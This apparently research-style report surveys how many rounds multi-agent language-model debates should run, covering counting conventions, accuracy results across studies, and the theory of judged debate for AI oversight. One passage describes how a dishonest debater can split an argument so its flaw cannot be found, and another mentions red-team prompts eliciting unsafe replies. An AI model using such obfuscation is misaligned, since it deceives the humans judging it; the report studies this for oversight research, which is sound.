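# How many rounds language-model agents should debate

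## What a round of debate is and how rounds are counted

Multi-agent debate is a method of answering questions with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several agents, each a running copy of a model, answer the same question, then read one another's answers and reply or revise their own. They can repeat this exchange as many times as the computing budget allows. Researchers have tried from one to thirteen exchanges and disagree about how many are worthwhile.

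In a *round* of debate, every agent writes once. In most set-ups, the agents write their first answers independently, before reading any others. Each later round, written after reading the other agents' answers, is an *exchange*, so three rounds counted from the independent answers contain two exchanges. An agent "reads" when a controlling program pastes text into its prompt, and the pasted text differs from study to study.

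### One problem, three agents

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate their method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* with a school word problem. The task is to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Their illustration has two agents, here called A and B. This report adds an invented third agent, C, because most of their experiments used three.

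In round 1, each agent's prompt contains the problem, a request to explain the reasoning, and an instruction to put the final number in a box. Agent A subtracts 35 in the wrong place, which leaves the number of rubies unknown. It tries a few values and settles on 40, which gives 225 gems. Agent B gets 595. Agent C doubles the diamonds instead of the rubies and gets 665.

In the first exchange, the code that Du and colleagues released adds a new message to each agent's conversation. Agent A's prompt now contains the original problem, A's own solution, the full solutions of B and C, including their working, and then the problem again, with a request to answer it using the other solutions "as additional information". B and C each get the other two agents' solutions in the same way. All three work from the round 1 solutions, so none sees the others' new answers while writing its own. A adopts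 B's figure of 140 rubies but still subtracts 35 from the emeralds, and changes its answer to 560. B stays at 595. C sees from B's working that the doubling applies to rubies, and changes its answer to 595.

The second exchange repeats the procedure with the round 2 solutions. The round 1 solutions stay in the conversation, so each agent now has six earlier solutions in its prompt, two of its own and four from the others. Agent A changes its answer from 560 to 595, and all three agents now agree.

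Finally, the program takes the most frequent number. After round 3 the vote for 595 is unanimous, and after round 2 it would already have won two to one. After round 1 the agents had three different numbers, and the released code breaks a tie by returning the first number in the list, which would have been A's 225. In this example, the first exchange corrects the voted answer, and the second only brings the last agent into agreement. The example doesn't show how often real debates go this way.

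In the last step of the published illustration, Agent A writes that it agrees with the other solution and repeats the number without redoing the sum. This may be a correction, or it may be *conformity*, which means adopting a peer's answer because the peer holds it. The transcript would look the same either way.

Other studies give agents different material to read, so one exchange can include much more text in one study than in another. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, give each agent the question, its own previous response and the other agents' previous responses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, run eight agents and let each read only two of the others per round. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge in a group of agents, each agent states its reasoning, stance and confidence,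 but its neighbours see only the reasoning.

### Three things people want from a debate

The form just described is *revise-and-vote debate*. The agents work towards a common answer, which is decided by majority and is either right or wrong. Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google Brain, tried it with a ChatGPT model of the time on six tasks that ranged from arithmetic to chess. They mostly used three agents and two rounds to limit computation, though they report that further rounds helped on arithmetic. In this form of debate, another round is worth running if it turns more wrong answers right than right answers wrong, by enough to justify the extra computation.

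In *judged debate*, agents argue for opposing answers before a person or a model that decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to check powerful AI systems, and Du and colleagues name it as the work most similar to their own. The judge often could not have settled the question alone, and the debaters don't need to agree. A turn that changes neither debater's position can still be useful if it shows the judge where one of them went wrong. A turn can also do harm by making the wrong side more persuasive.

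The two forms overlap. At about the same time as Du and colleagues, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, used opposed debaters and a model as judge to get better answers. They argued that once a single model checking its own work has become confident of an answer, further reflection yields no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. So they prompted one debater to give its view and a second to disagree with it. One of their puzzles asks how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Dividing one circumference by the other gives three, but the small circle makes one more turn by travelling round the large one. The second debater points this out, and the judge correctly picks four. These debates run for at most three iterations, and the judge may end them sooner.

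The third use is *open discussion* of questions with no agreed answer. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had four models argue over 71 motions from the world university debating championships. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used 50 opinion questions from international surveys. One of Qian's questions asks whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Two models both first chose "completely disagree". One then attacked two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The second model accepted both criticisms and rewrote its position but kept its choice, so comparing only the final answers would miss the change.

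A debate on a policy question should clarify the arguments and show where the agents disagree. Another round is worthwhile if it adds an argument or shows that the agents still disagree after reading each other's arguments. There is no correctness score to help decide when to stop, and no particular reason to expect that the number of rounds that works for arithmetic will also work for policy questions.

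Debates also end in different ways. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three main ways to turn many replies into one answer: a majority vote, a judge, or consensus, where nobody objects to the proposed solution. Almost every paper in that review also sets a fixed maximum number of iterations to stop debates from looping forever, and this is often the only decision about length.

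### Why "three rounds" can mean two things

Researchers start counting rounds at different points, and the confusion goes back to Du and colleagues, who give their usual setting as three agents and two rounds of debate. They also write that a round of debate starts after the agents have produced their initial responses, which suggests two exchanges. But their illustrations label the independent answers "Round 1", and in their released code the agents read each other's answers only from the second pass of the loop, so two rounds would give one exchange. One exchange is the better reading, but it is not quite certain, because the script that scores the school mathematics answers opens a file named for three agents and three rounds.

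Wang and colleagues also count the independent answer as round 1, and they say so. Their round 3 therefore comes after two exchanges, and their full 14-round debates contain 13 exchanges. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* counts the same way, as does Morandi (2026) in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, where one round is a plain vote among three models and five rounds take fifteen model calls. Morandi's method stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, which by this count means there was almost no debate.

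Batra and colleagues call the independent answer round 0, so their three rounds are three exchanges. They follow the protocol in *Debate or Vote* (Choi and colleagues, 2025), which also counts from zero. Other papers leave the independent answers unnumbered and start counting at the first exchange. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn and colleagues (2025) collect initial responses before starting the debate rounds. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), on agents that turn written problems into optimisation models, compares zero to three debate rounds, with zero meaning no debate. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) defines a round as a single exchange of feedback between two agents. Counting from round 0 and counting from the first exchange give the same number, so a reader only has to decide whether to subtract one to get the number of exchanges.

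Debates in which agents speak in turn are harder to convert into rounds. In Liang and colleagues' first iteration, the affirmative side speaks before it has read anything, and the negative side replies to it. Qian counts each reply after the independent answers as one turn, so when two agents alternate, four turns give each agent two replies. Lai's debates have no independent round, because the second speaker's prompt already includes the first speech. Four models share eight speeches, an average of two each.

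| Study | What the count starts from | Length as reported | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Independent answer | 2 rounds | 1 (on the likelier reading) |
| Wang and colleagues | Independent answer | 3 or 14 rounds | 2 or 13 |
| Morandi | Independent answer | 5 rounds | 4 |
| *Redundancy Is Not Independence* | Independent answer | K rounds | K − 1 |
| Batra and colleagues | Zero | 3 or 12 rounds | 3 or 12 |
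| Choi and colleagues | Zero | Round t | t |
| Wynn and colleagues | First exchange | T rounds | T |
| *From Soliloquy to Agora* | First exchange | 0 to 3 rounds | 0 to 3 |
| *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* | First exchange | 1 to 5 rounds | 1 to 5 |
| Liang and colleagues | Affirmative side's opening | Up to 3 iterations | Up to 2, plus the negative side's first reply |
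| Qian | First reply | 4 turns, two agents | 2 |
| Lai | First speech | 8 turns, four agents | No exact equivalent; 7 speeches follow an earlier one |

From here on, this report gives debate lengths in exchanges. Wang and colleagues' result at "round 3" and Batra and colleagues' result after "three rounds" come from debates that differ in length by one exchange, though a reader could easily take them to be equally long. That difference matters because the dispute is about whether to stop after one exchange or two.

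### What a debate has to beat

*Independent voting* is a much simpler alternative to any debate that ends in a countable answer. It collects several answers, none of which is shown to any other agent, and takes the most common one. When all the answers come from one model, researchers usually call it self-consistency.

The comparison is fair only on a *matched budget*, where both methods may use the same number of generations or the same number of tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. The treasure-chest debate used nine generations, three for the initial answers and three for each of the two exchanges, so it should be compared with a vote among nine independent answers. Three of those answers would have split three ways, as they did above, but the other six might well have settled the vote without any exchange. Matching the number of generations still favours debate somewhat,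 because its later prompts are longer and cost more. ICLR Blogposts' *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, which compared five debate systems with simpler methods, accordingly raised the budget for self-consistency as the debates grew.

Voting works only when the answers can be counted. When Du and colleagues asked for short biographies of computer scientists, they left the majority vote out of the comparison because no two biographies are directly comparable. Votes can be counted on a question of values, but they show only which answer is most popular.

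A second comparison isolates the effect of the other agents. Batra and colleagues run a condition called reflection, in which the same agents work on the same questions for the same number of rounds, but with their peers' responses removed from the message. An agent may change its answer on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to its peers. If accuracy rises as much under reflection as under debate, the gain came from the extra attempts rather than from reading peers' responses. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* includes a solo run for the same purpose. Reflection and independent voting test different things, so a debate can be more accurate than one and less accurate than the other.

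Researchers have defended four answers to the question of how long a debate should be:

- Many exchanges: agents correct each other gradually, and a debate that stops early stops before the corrections have worked through.
- One or two: the first replies bring out most of the useful criticism and the real differences, and later ones mostly repeat them or pull the group towards a shared mistake.
- None: the gain comes from having several independent answers to count, so the money should go on more answers.
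- As many as each case needs: questions differ too much for any fixed number, so a *stopping rule*, a test applied after each round, should decide whether the debate goes on.

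## The case for longer debates

Du and colleagues provided the first evidence that longer debates do better. They had three agents debate arithmetic problems such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27 and varied the number of rounds. Accuracy rose with each round up to the fourth and then stayed about level. They probably counted the agents' initial answers as the first round, so four rounds would contain three exchanges.

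The treasure-chest problem suggests how this could happen: Agent A, which had made two mistakes, needed both exchanges to reach the right answer.

Du and colleagues also used two prompts to vary how readily the agents deferred to each other. One asked each agent for an updated answer based on the other agents' opinions, and the other told it to use those opinions as additional advice. With the second prompt, the agents took longer to agree and more often settled on correct answers. So extra exchanges may help only if agents hold on to their own reasoning for a while.

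The benefit of debate may have levelled off after three exchanges partly because of the limits of 2023 models. In long debates, the agents focused mostly on the latest replies, and Du and colleagues expected models with longer memories to handle such debates better. Results from newer models do not clearly support this prediction. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports almost no benefit after the first exchange.

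In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect than Du and colleagues had. They compared CIPHER, a method that lets models exchange numerical vectors instead of words, with ordinary debates in English. Extra rounds helped both kinds of debate "eke out a small gain" but required more responses.

In their test, two Llama models of unequal strength debated 200 arithmetic problems in English. The weaker model's score rose from 32.5% to 56.0% after one exchange and 60.5% after two. The stronger model's score fell from 73.0% to 69.0%, then recovered to 72.0%. Because the stronger model scored lowest after one exchange, there is some reason to run a second, but the evidence is weak. The recovery amounts to six problems, and the model still finished below its starting score.

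### Do harder problems need more exchanges?

Perhaps agents need little debate on easy questions and more on hard ones. *From Soliloquy to Agora* offers some support. Its system, Agora-Opt, has two teams of agents, one on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3. Each team turns a written problem into equations and then into code for a solver, a program that finds the best solution. The teams debate only if a solver fails or the solvers return different values, and they have at most three exchanges.

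On IndustryOR, one of the harder benchmarks, *From Soliloquy to Agora* reports 71.0% accuracy after the first exchange and 74.0% after the third. The system's better team, DeepSeek-V3, also scored 71.0% without debate, so the system's entire lead over that team came from the later exchanges. The lead is probably only about three problems, because the IndustryOR scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 problems.

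On NL4Opt, an easier benchmark, accuracy fell from 93.4% after two exchanges to 92.5% after three. The researchers suggest that the models overthink simple problems. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also wavered in later exchanges on OPT-Principled, which they assembled to be difficult and on which GPT-4o working alone scores 16%.

The same study reports a large accuracy gain after one exchange, but this is not strong evidence for stopping there, because most of the gain, and possibly all of it, has nothing to do with debate. On a benchmark called ComplexLP, accuracy rises from 54.1% with no debate to 79.3% after one exchange. The lower figure is the score of plain GPT-4o, without the team structure or the memory of past solutions, and the GPT-4o team scores 79.3% before it debates anyone.

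One of the study's worked cases needed all three exchanges. The problem was to buy two brands of paint as cheaply as possible while meeting chemical requirements. DeepSeek-V3 allowed fractions of a can and got a cost of $68.06. GPT-4o required whole cans and got $78.00, the intended answer. In the first exchange each adopted the other's approach, so they still disagreed. They swapped back in the second, and in the third GPT-4o kept to whole cans and DeepSeek-V3 switched to them.

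If the debate had stopped after two exchanges, Agora-Opt would have chosen the team whose solution had changed less, but both teams had just reversed their positions. Still, the teams do not seem to have approached the truth gradually. They had disagreed about one point from the start, whether a can is divisible, and they kept switching sides on it until one team kept its position.

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) chose the length of their debates after a pilot on 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Most of the gain in accuracy came between rounds 1 and 4, with little afterwards. Their three agents speak in turn, so the second and third have something to read even in round 1, and four rounds amount to slightly more than three exchanges. The pilot supports a limit of about that length. It is weaker evidence that the third exchange matters, because they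 give no exact figures by round, and most of the gain could have come in round 2.

Their main experiments support the earlier point about agents that give in too easily. More rounds help little once the only agent with the right answer has abandoned it. Two weaker agents spoke first and a stronger one last. In one debate, about how engineers choose the dimensions of a machine key, the stronger agent immediately adopted the weaker agents' wrong answer, though it had answered correctly when working alone. No agent changed its answer in the next three rounds. When a prompt made the stronger agent less agreeable, it defended its answer, and both weaker agents accepted it in the next round. Across ten model pairings, this prompt raised accuracy on the SuperGPQA benchmark from 49.3% to 53.0%. Giving it to the weaker agents instead lowered accuracy to 47.6%.

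Questions about cause and effect show a clearer link between difficulty and the value of debate. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions. The easiest were about statistical association. The hardest were counterfactual, such as whether Bob, who drank coffee and scored 85%, would have scored lower without it. The models agreed immediately on 93% of the easiest questions but disputed about a quarter of the counterfactual ones. Debate also helped more on the hard questions. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.4% on counterfactuals, and from 93.8% to 96.2% on association.

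Harder questions needed a debate more often, but seldom a long one. Most of these disputes ended in what Vamosi and Forkert call the third round, where a round is a single message. The first model answers, the second criticises, and the first replies, usually by conceding. Even the full four rounds give each model only two turns. Only 148 questions ended without agreement, and Vamosi and Forkert calculate that resolving all of them correctly would add just 0.55% to overall accuracy.

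Other recent results count against longer debates. In *L-MAD* (2026), accuracy on legal reasoning fell as debates grew longer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one small model improved with each round on hard arithmetic, but another ended well below its starting score.

### Why more turns should help in theory

A different argument for longer debates comes from the theory of judged debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) concluded that a judge with limited time can decide a wider range of questions as the number of turns grows, provided both debaters always make their best move.

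"AI safety via debate" gives a non-mathematical example about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. If the debate had ended before Bob's reply, the judge would have wrongly chosen Alaska.

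The general argument uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The judge here is a program that runs in *polynomial time*: its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, it can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater may first offer a solution, the judge only has to check it, which gives the class NP. If a second debater may then object, the judge can settle whether any proposal survives every possible objection. With *n* turns, the judge can decide questions of the form

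∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here *q* is the question, each *x* is a debater's statement, and *H* is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the first debater can convince the judge by choosing the right opening statement and the right answer to each reply, whatever the opponent says. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that each extra turn lets debates settle problems that shorter ones cannot.

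If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Trying every line of play would take a very long time, but the computer only has to keep one line in memory at a time.

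### A dispute that narrows to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are actually 11. The judge can add and has time to check whether one number is prime, but not all 32. On each turn, Alice must divide the disputed range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

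| Turn | Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 17–32 |
| 2 | 17–32 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 25–32 |
| 3 | 25–32 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 25–28 |
| 4 | 25–28 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 27–28 |
| 5 | 27–28 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 27 |

Alice ends up claiming that 27 is prime. The judge divides it by three, and she loses. She could not avoid this, because her two halves must add up to her total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half. If she had said 11 at the start, she could have defended either half on every turn.

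Doubling the range of numbers adds only one turn, so a dispute over a million numbers takes about 20 turns. Irving and colleagues therefore call their debates short. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end, and a debater who switches to another loses.

Here all of the benefit comes on the last turn, whereas in the experiments above most of it came from the first exchange. After three turns the dispute has narrowed to four numbers, and a judge who can test only one of them still doesn't know who is right.

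### Where the argument stops applying

None of this carries over to revise-and-vote debate. The argument requires every turn to address only part of the previous claim, but Du and colleagues' agents answer the whole problem again in every exchange. No agent has to say which line of another's working is wrong, or keep to that objection in the next round. Changing one's answer loses the game that Irving and colleagues describe, whereas revise-and-vote debate is meant to make agents change their answers. At the end, the program counts the answers, and nobody checks a fact.

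Agora-Opt and CRAwDAD come somewhat closer. Agora-Opt's agents look for specific faults in each other's equations, and CRAwDAD's second speaker looks for a flaw in the first one's reasoning. But running Agora-Opt's solver shows only whether the code runs and what value it returns, so it could not have settled whether the paint came in whole cans.

The argument also assumes that the debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues say it is only an analogy. In the prime example, Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even when both debaters know that there is a flaw somewhere. More turns don't help an opponent who has to guess on each of them.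 This *obfuscated arguments problem* arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning it.

The proposed remedy is for Bob to give a probability for each part of Alice's argument. Alice then has to show where one of his probabilities is wrong, and if neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins. The drawback is that Alice also loses with some correct arguments, when a small change in the probability of one part would overturn the conclusion.

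### How many turns a narrowing debate needs

Later theoretical work suggests that the number of turns matters less than whether the dispute narrows. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the amount grows only with the logarithm of the input size, so about 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits.

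Cross-examination needs very few turns. Alice writes out her whole computation, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. In the prime example, Alice would list all 32 numbers with a verdict on each, and Bob would point to 27. One long statement and one short reply replace five rounds of halving. But for a million numbers, Alice would have to write a million verdicts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which gives guarantees for honest debaters with limited computing time, also requires them to write out the full argument. With more turns, debaters can write less because they spell out only the part in dispute.

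When Bob can't tell which part of an argument is false, each extra level of debate makes him less likely to find it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, calculated how quickly his chance falls. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them are and do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts in her favour are unsound or don't support it. Bob can pick one of those she counts at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement. If the debate has to go down another level of the same kind, his chance may be only one in 16, and after five levels about one in a thousand. He has to repeat the debate to make up for this.

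That is still far less work than checking everything, because five levels with 99 papers or sub-claims at each level contain about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement comes from answers to questions. Each added level therefore multiplies the number of debates needed, by four in this example.

A fixed limit of two or three exchanges makes little sense for a protocol that narrows the dispute. The right length depends on the size of the argument and how much the judge can check. Halving a solution of 1,000 steps until one is left takes ten turns, and stopping after three would leave the judge with about 125 steps. If the critic can name the faulty step straight away, a single reply is enough.

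The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses an example from software review to show how such a debate might go in ordinary language. A reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the programmer traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only the version number, which would not have been enough if the debate had ended earlier.

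The example is hypothetical, and the 2026 paper lists as an open question whether debates between real language models need as little checking as the theory predicts.

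## The case for stopping after one or two exchanges

Revise-and-vote debate has no rule that narrows a dispute, so another exchange is useful only if it gives the agents something they have not already read. The argument for stopping early is that the first exchange provides new material and later ones mostly repeat it.

In the treasure-chest problem, the first exchange gave each agent two solutions written independently of its own. The second exchange still helped Agent A with its second mistake, but it gave the agents only revisions of the three solutions they had already read, and no new independent attempts.

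*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) models this mathematically, with two sources of accuracy. The first is the vote, which cancels out scattered errors. The second is criticism, since an agent that has read its peers may be more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it. If criticism gives no such advantage, each agent's chance of being right stays the same on average however long the debate lasts, and all the improvement comes from the vote. If the advantage exists and persists, the improvement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from four rounds to eight adds about as much as going from two to four.

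Meanwhile, the agents read more of the same text each round, so their errors coincide more often and the vote cancels fewer of them. By the usual statistical formula, eight agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Together, the two effects should make accuracy rise early, level off and possibly fall later. When it levels off depends on how well the agents criticise one another. The paper proposes a way to train models to do this better, so that point may change.

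### Thirteen exchanges against two

Wang and colleagues at the University of Liverpool compared debates of 13 exchanges with debates that stopped after two. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions from five benchmarks. In each exchange, every copy read the latest answers of two others, picked at random.

The long debates averaged 76.87% accuracy and used about 57,400 tokens a question. The short ones averaged 77.33% and used about 12,400. Stopping early therefore saved nearly four-fifths of the tokens, with no loss of average accuracy. (Rules that let each debate decide when to stop used more tokens than the fixed limit and were no more accurate on average.)

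On the individual benchmarks, the long debates did better on school science questions, tied on one set of academic questions and scored slightly lower on the other three. The largest gap was two points, on GSM8K, where the long debates' scores had a standard deviation of 3.46 points across runs.

When each agent reads only two others, a second exchange can give it more answers to draw on. After the first exchange, each agent has drawn on three independent answers, its own and two others. In the second, it reads two agents that have each drawn on three, so at best it has now drawn on all eight. But average accuracy was already close to its peak after one exchange and stayed there through four. Wang and colleagues found no reliable difference between stopping after two exchanges and stopping after one, three or four, and they don't present two as the best number.

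They then tested four models on three of the benchmarks, this time measuring accuracy after two exchanges and after 13 in the same debates. Each cell below gives the two accuracies in that order.

| Model | ARC-Challenge (school science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.67 / 91.33 | 90.00 / 90.00 | 48.67 / 42.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.00 / 94.67 | 94.67 / 94.00 | 66.67 / 66.00 |
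| GPT-4.1 | 94.67 / 93.33 | 91.33 / 96.00 | 60.67 / 62.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.00 / 84.67 | 99.33 / 98.67 | 58.67 / 54.67 |

The short debate scored higher in eight of the 12 comparisons and lower in three. The clearest exception is GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, which gained almost five points from the 11 extra exchanges. This gain probably didn't depend on which agents read which, because two other sets of 13-exchange debates that chose peers differently scored 96.67% and 97.33%.

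GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, did worse in long debates on ARC-Challenge. It scored 88.00% after two exchanges, but no more than 84.67% in any of the three sets of long debates. The later exchanges therefore probably helped one model and hurt the other. An average across models and benchmarks hides this difference, so it is a poor guide for someone who plans to use GPT-4.1 for arithmetic.

### How much the first exchange brings

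Measuring the value of the first exchange also requires a score from before it, which Ferreira, Liu and Zheng provide in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They tested 23 publicly downloadable models, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, on arithmetic, GSM8K, academic multiple-choice questions from MMLU, commonsense multiple-choice questions and short biographies of computer scientists. They chose small models because the strongest ones already get nearly everything right on these benchmarks, which leaves little for debate to improve.

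Researchers mainly tested whether debate works because the agents differ. Over more than 5,500 runs, they varied the agents' assigned personas, the randomness of their answers and the models themselves. None of these changes gave debate an advantage over simple voting with the same number of answers.

The experiment on debate length used ten teams of three different models, one team for each possible mix of strong, middling and weak members. Each team answered the same 100 questions per task in debates with zero to four exchanges.

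| Exchanges | Average | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 74.1% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 87.2% | 98.3% | 93.2% | 76.4% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 94.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 99.2% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 78.6% |

On average, the first exchange produced about nine-tenths of the largest improvement seen at any debate length. Ferreira and colleagues advise anyone who does run a debate to stop after that exchange.

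The plateau in average accuracy, though, comes partly from averaging tasks with different trends. On GSM8K, accuracy rose with every exchange, and the first contributed only about half of the gain. On commonsense questions, accuracy peaked after one exchange and ended below the score with no exchange.

The average gain from the first exchange also depends heavily on one team. The team of only weak models rose from 61.5% to 74.2% in that exchange, then lost some of the gain. Its 12.7-point rise adds about 1.3 points to the ten-team average, which is half of the 2.6-point improvement. The other nine teams gained an average of about 1.5 points.

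Ferreira and colleagues also studied debates that began with a wrong majority. Across their experiments, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of these majorities and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%, with the corrections concentrated in the first exchange. The mechanism predicts this, because the other agents can see a minority agent's better reasoning in the first exchange, and if they reject it, later rounds mostly repeat it. Debate also led agents to switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0% of cases, compared with 7.6% for switches from wrong to right.

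*The Cost of Consensus* uses a different measure of what each exchange adds, the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer. For a team of small Qwen models, this was 39.7% before any exchange, 66.3% after the first and 64.5% after the second. On at least a quarter of the questions, no agent had the right answer until the first exchange, so that exchange did more than spread existing correct answers. Some of the new answers may have come simply from answering again, but the second exchange brought no further net gain.

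The first exchange can also be the harmful one. In the same study, a team of Ministral models fell from 27.7% to 18.3% on hard arithmetic after one exchange and recovered only to 20.7% after two. The stronger Llama model in Pham and colleagues' experiment also did best with no exchange and worst after one.

### More agents or more rounds

If a lack of independent work is what limits a debate, adding agents should help more than adding rounds, because each new agent makes a fresh attempt at the problem instead of only replying to earlier ones.

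Several studies fit this prediction. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rounds and the number of agents on two sets of mathematics problems, one in text and one with images, using a different small model for each. With more rounds, accuracy fluctuated or stayed level, and on the text problems it fell a little after the first few. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on the text problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on the image problems, though three agents did better than four on both. In *L-MAD*, longer debates lowered accuracy, while adding agents improved it modestly.

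Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested discussions of up to ten rounds. Three agents discussed questions from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no answers depend on several facts, and then voted. The researchers did three runs of 330 questions at each discussion length. Accuracy fell slightly as discussions got longer, then jumped at the tenth round, for reasons that remain unclear. Adding agents to three-round discussions raised accuracy slightly.

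This set-up differs from the others in two ways. The agents spoke in turn, and later speakers tended to polish the first agent's draft instead of writing their own, so even the first-round drafts were not independent. When Kaesberg and colleagues made every agent write its own draft first, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The agents also remembered at most two rounds of messages. By round ten they could no longer read the original drafts, so the decline is weak evidence about agents that can read the whole discussion.

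Another of their experiments may help explain why late rounds achieve so little. They gave agents the final answer and asked whether they wanted to challenge it. On StrategyQA, agents that could also read the discussion challenged the answer 60% less often than agents that saw only the answer. Reading the discussion made them more inclined to accept the group's answer. The challenges they did make brought no improvement on average.

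Adding agents also adds votes, which would raise accuracy even if no agent read the others' answers. These results therefore support adding agents before adding rounds, but they are weaker evidence about why adding agents helps.

### Etiquette, safety and search results

Accuracy on tests outside mathematics and science mostly levels off just as early. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, two models judged whether the behaviour in each of about 2,600 short stories was acceptable in a particular country. Their accuracy was 79.7% after one exchange, and 79.3%, 79.5%, 78.5% and 79.5% after two, three, four and five.

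A larger model, which scored 79.2% alone, settled the cases on which the two debaters still disagreed, so it may have steadied those figures even as the debaters' own scores changed. Both debaters improved most in the first exchange. Gemma-2 rose from 68.9% alone to 76.7% after one exchange and 78.1% after five. Llama-3 rose from 63.7% to 66.5% after one exchange but then fell to 63.1%, mainly because it got stuck in loops that did not move the discussion forward.

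Deciding whether a document is relevant to a search query is a simpler task, and agents often agree on it immediately. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) took 651 cases of immediate agreement and had the agents continue debating. The share of false agreements was lowest in the second round, at 3.9%, and rose to 5.1% by the fifth. That is only about eight more cases, but the change had a consistent direction. In cases still unclear after two rounds, further discussion pushed the agents towards wrongly calling the document irrelevant.

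Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) measured safety instead of accuracy in *RedDebate*. They had agents discuss prompts written to provoke harmful replies, then counted the unsafe replies. They tried up to five rounds and got the best results with three, which in their procedure means two exchanges. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer joining a group of background agents also made most of its progress by the third round.

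*RedDebate* also gives a reason to continue after the answers look settled. Some models gave short, cautious replies at first and produced unsafe ones only when other agents questioned them further. The system turns such failures into written lessons for later debates. Ending each debate as soon as all the agents gave safe replies saved 46% of the model calls, but it lost some of the lessons, and the rate of unsafe replies rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. Extra rounds can therefore be useful in a debate meant to uncover faults, even when they would not improve the result of a vote.

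### How far these results can be trusted

The evidence for stopping early comes almost entirely from questions answered with a number, a letter, or yes or no. Once an agent has proposed the right option and explained it, the others have little to add. On a policy question, though, the fourth reply may raise a consideration that nobody has mentioned, and in a debate that narrows a dispute, the last turn may settle it. Ferreira and colleagues included biographies, which are closer to open-ended writing, but they report results by number of exchanges only for the four tasks that a program can mark.

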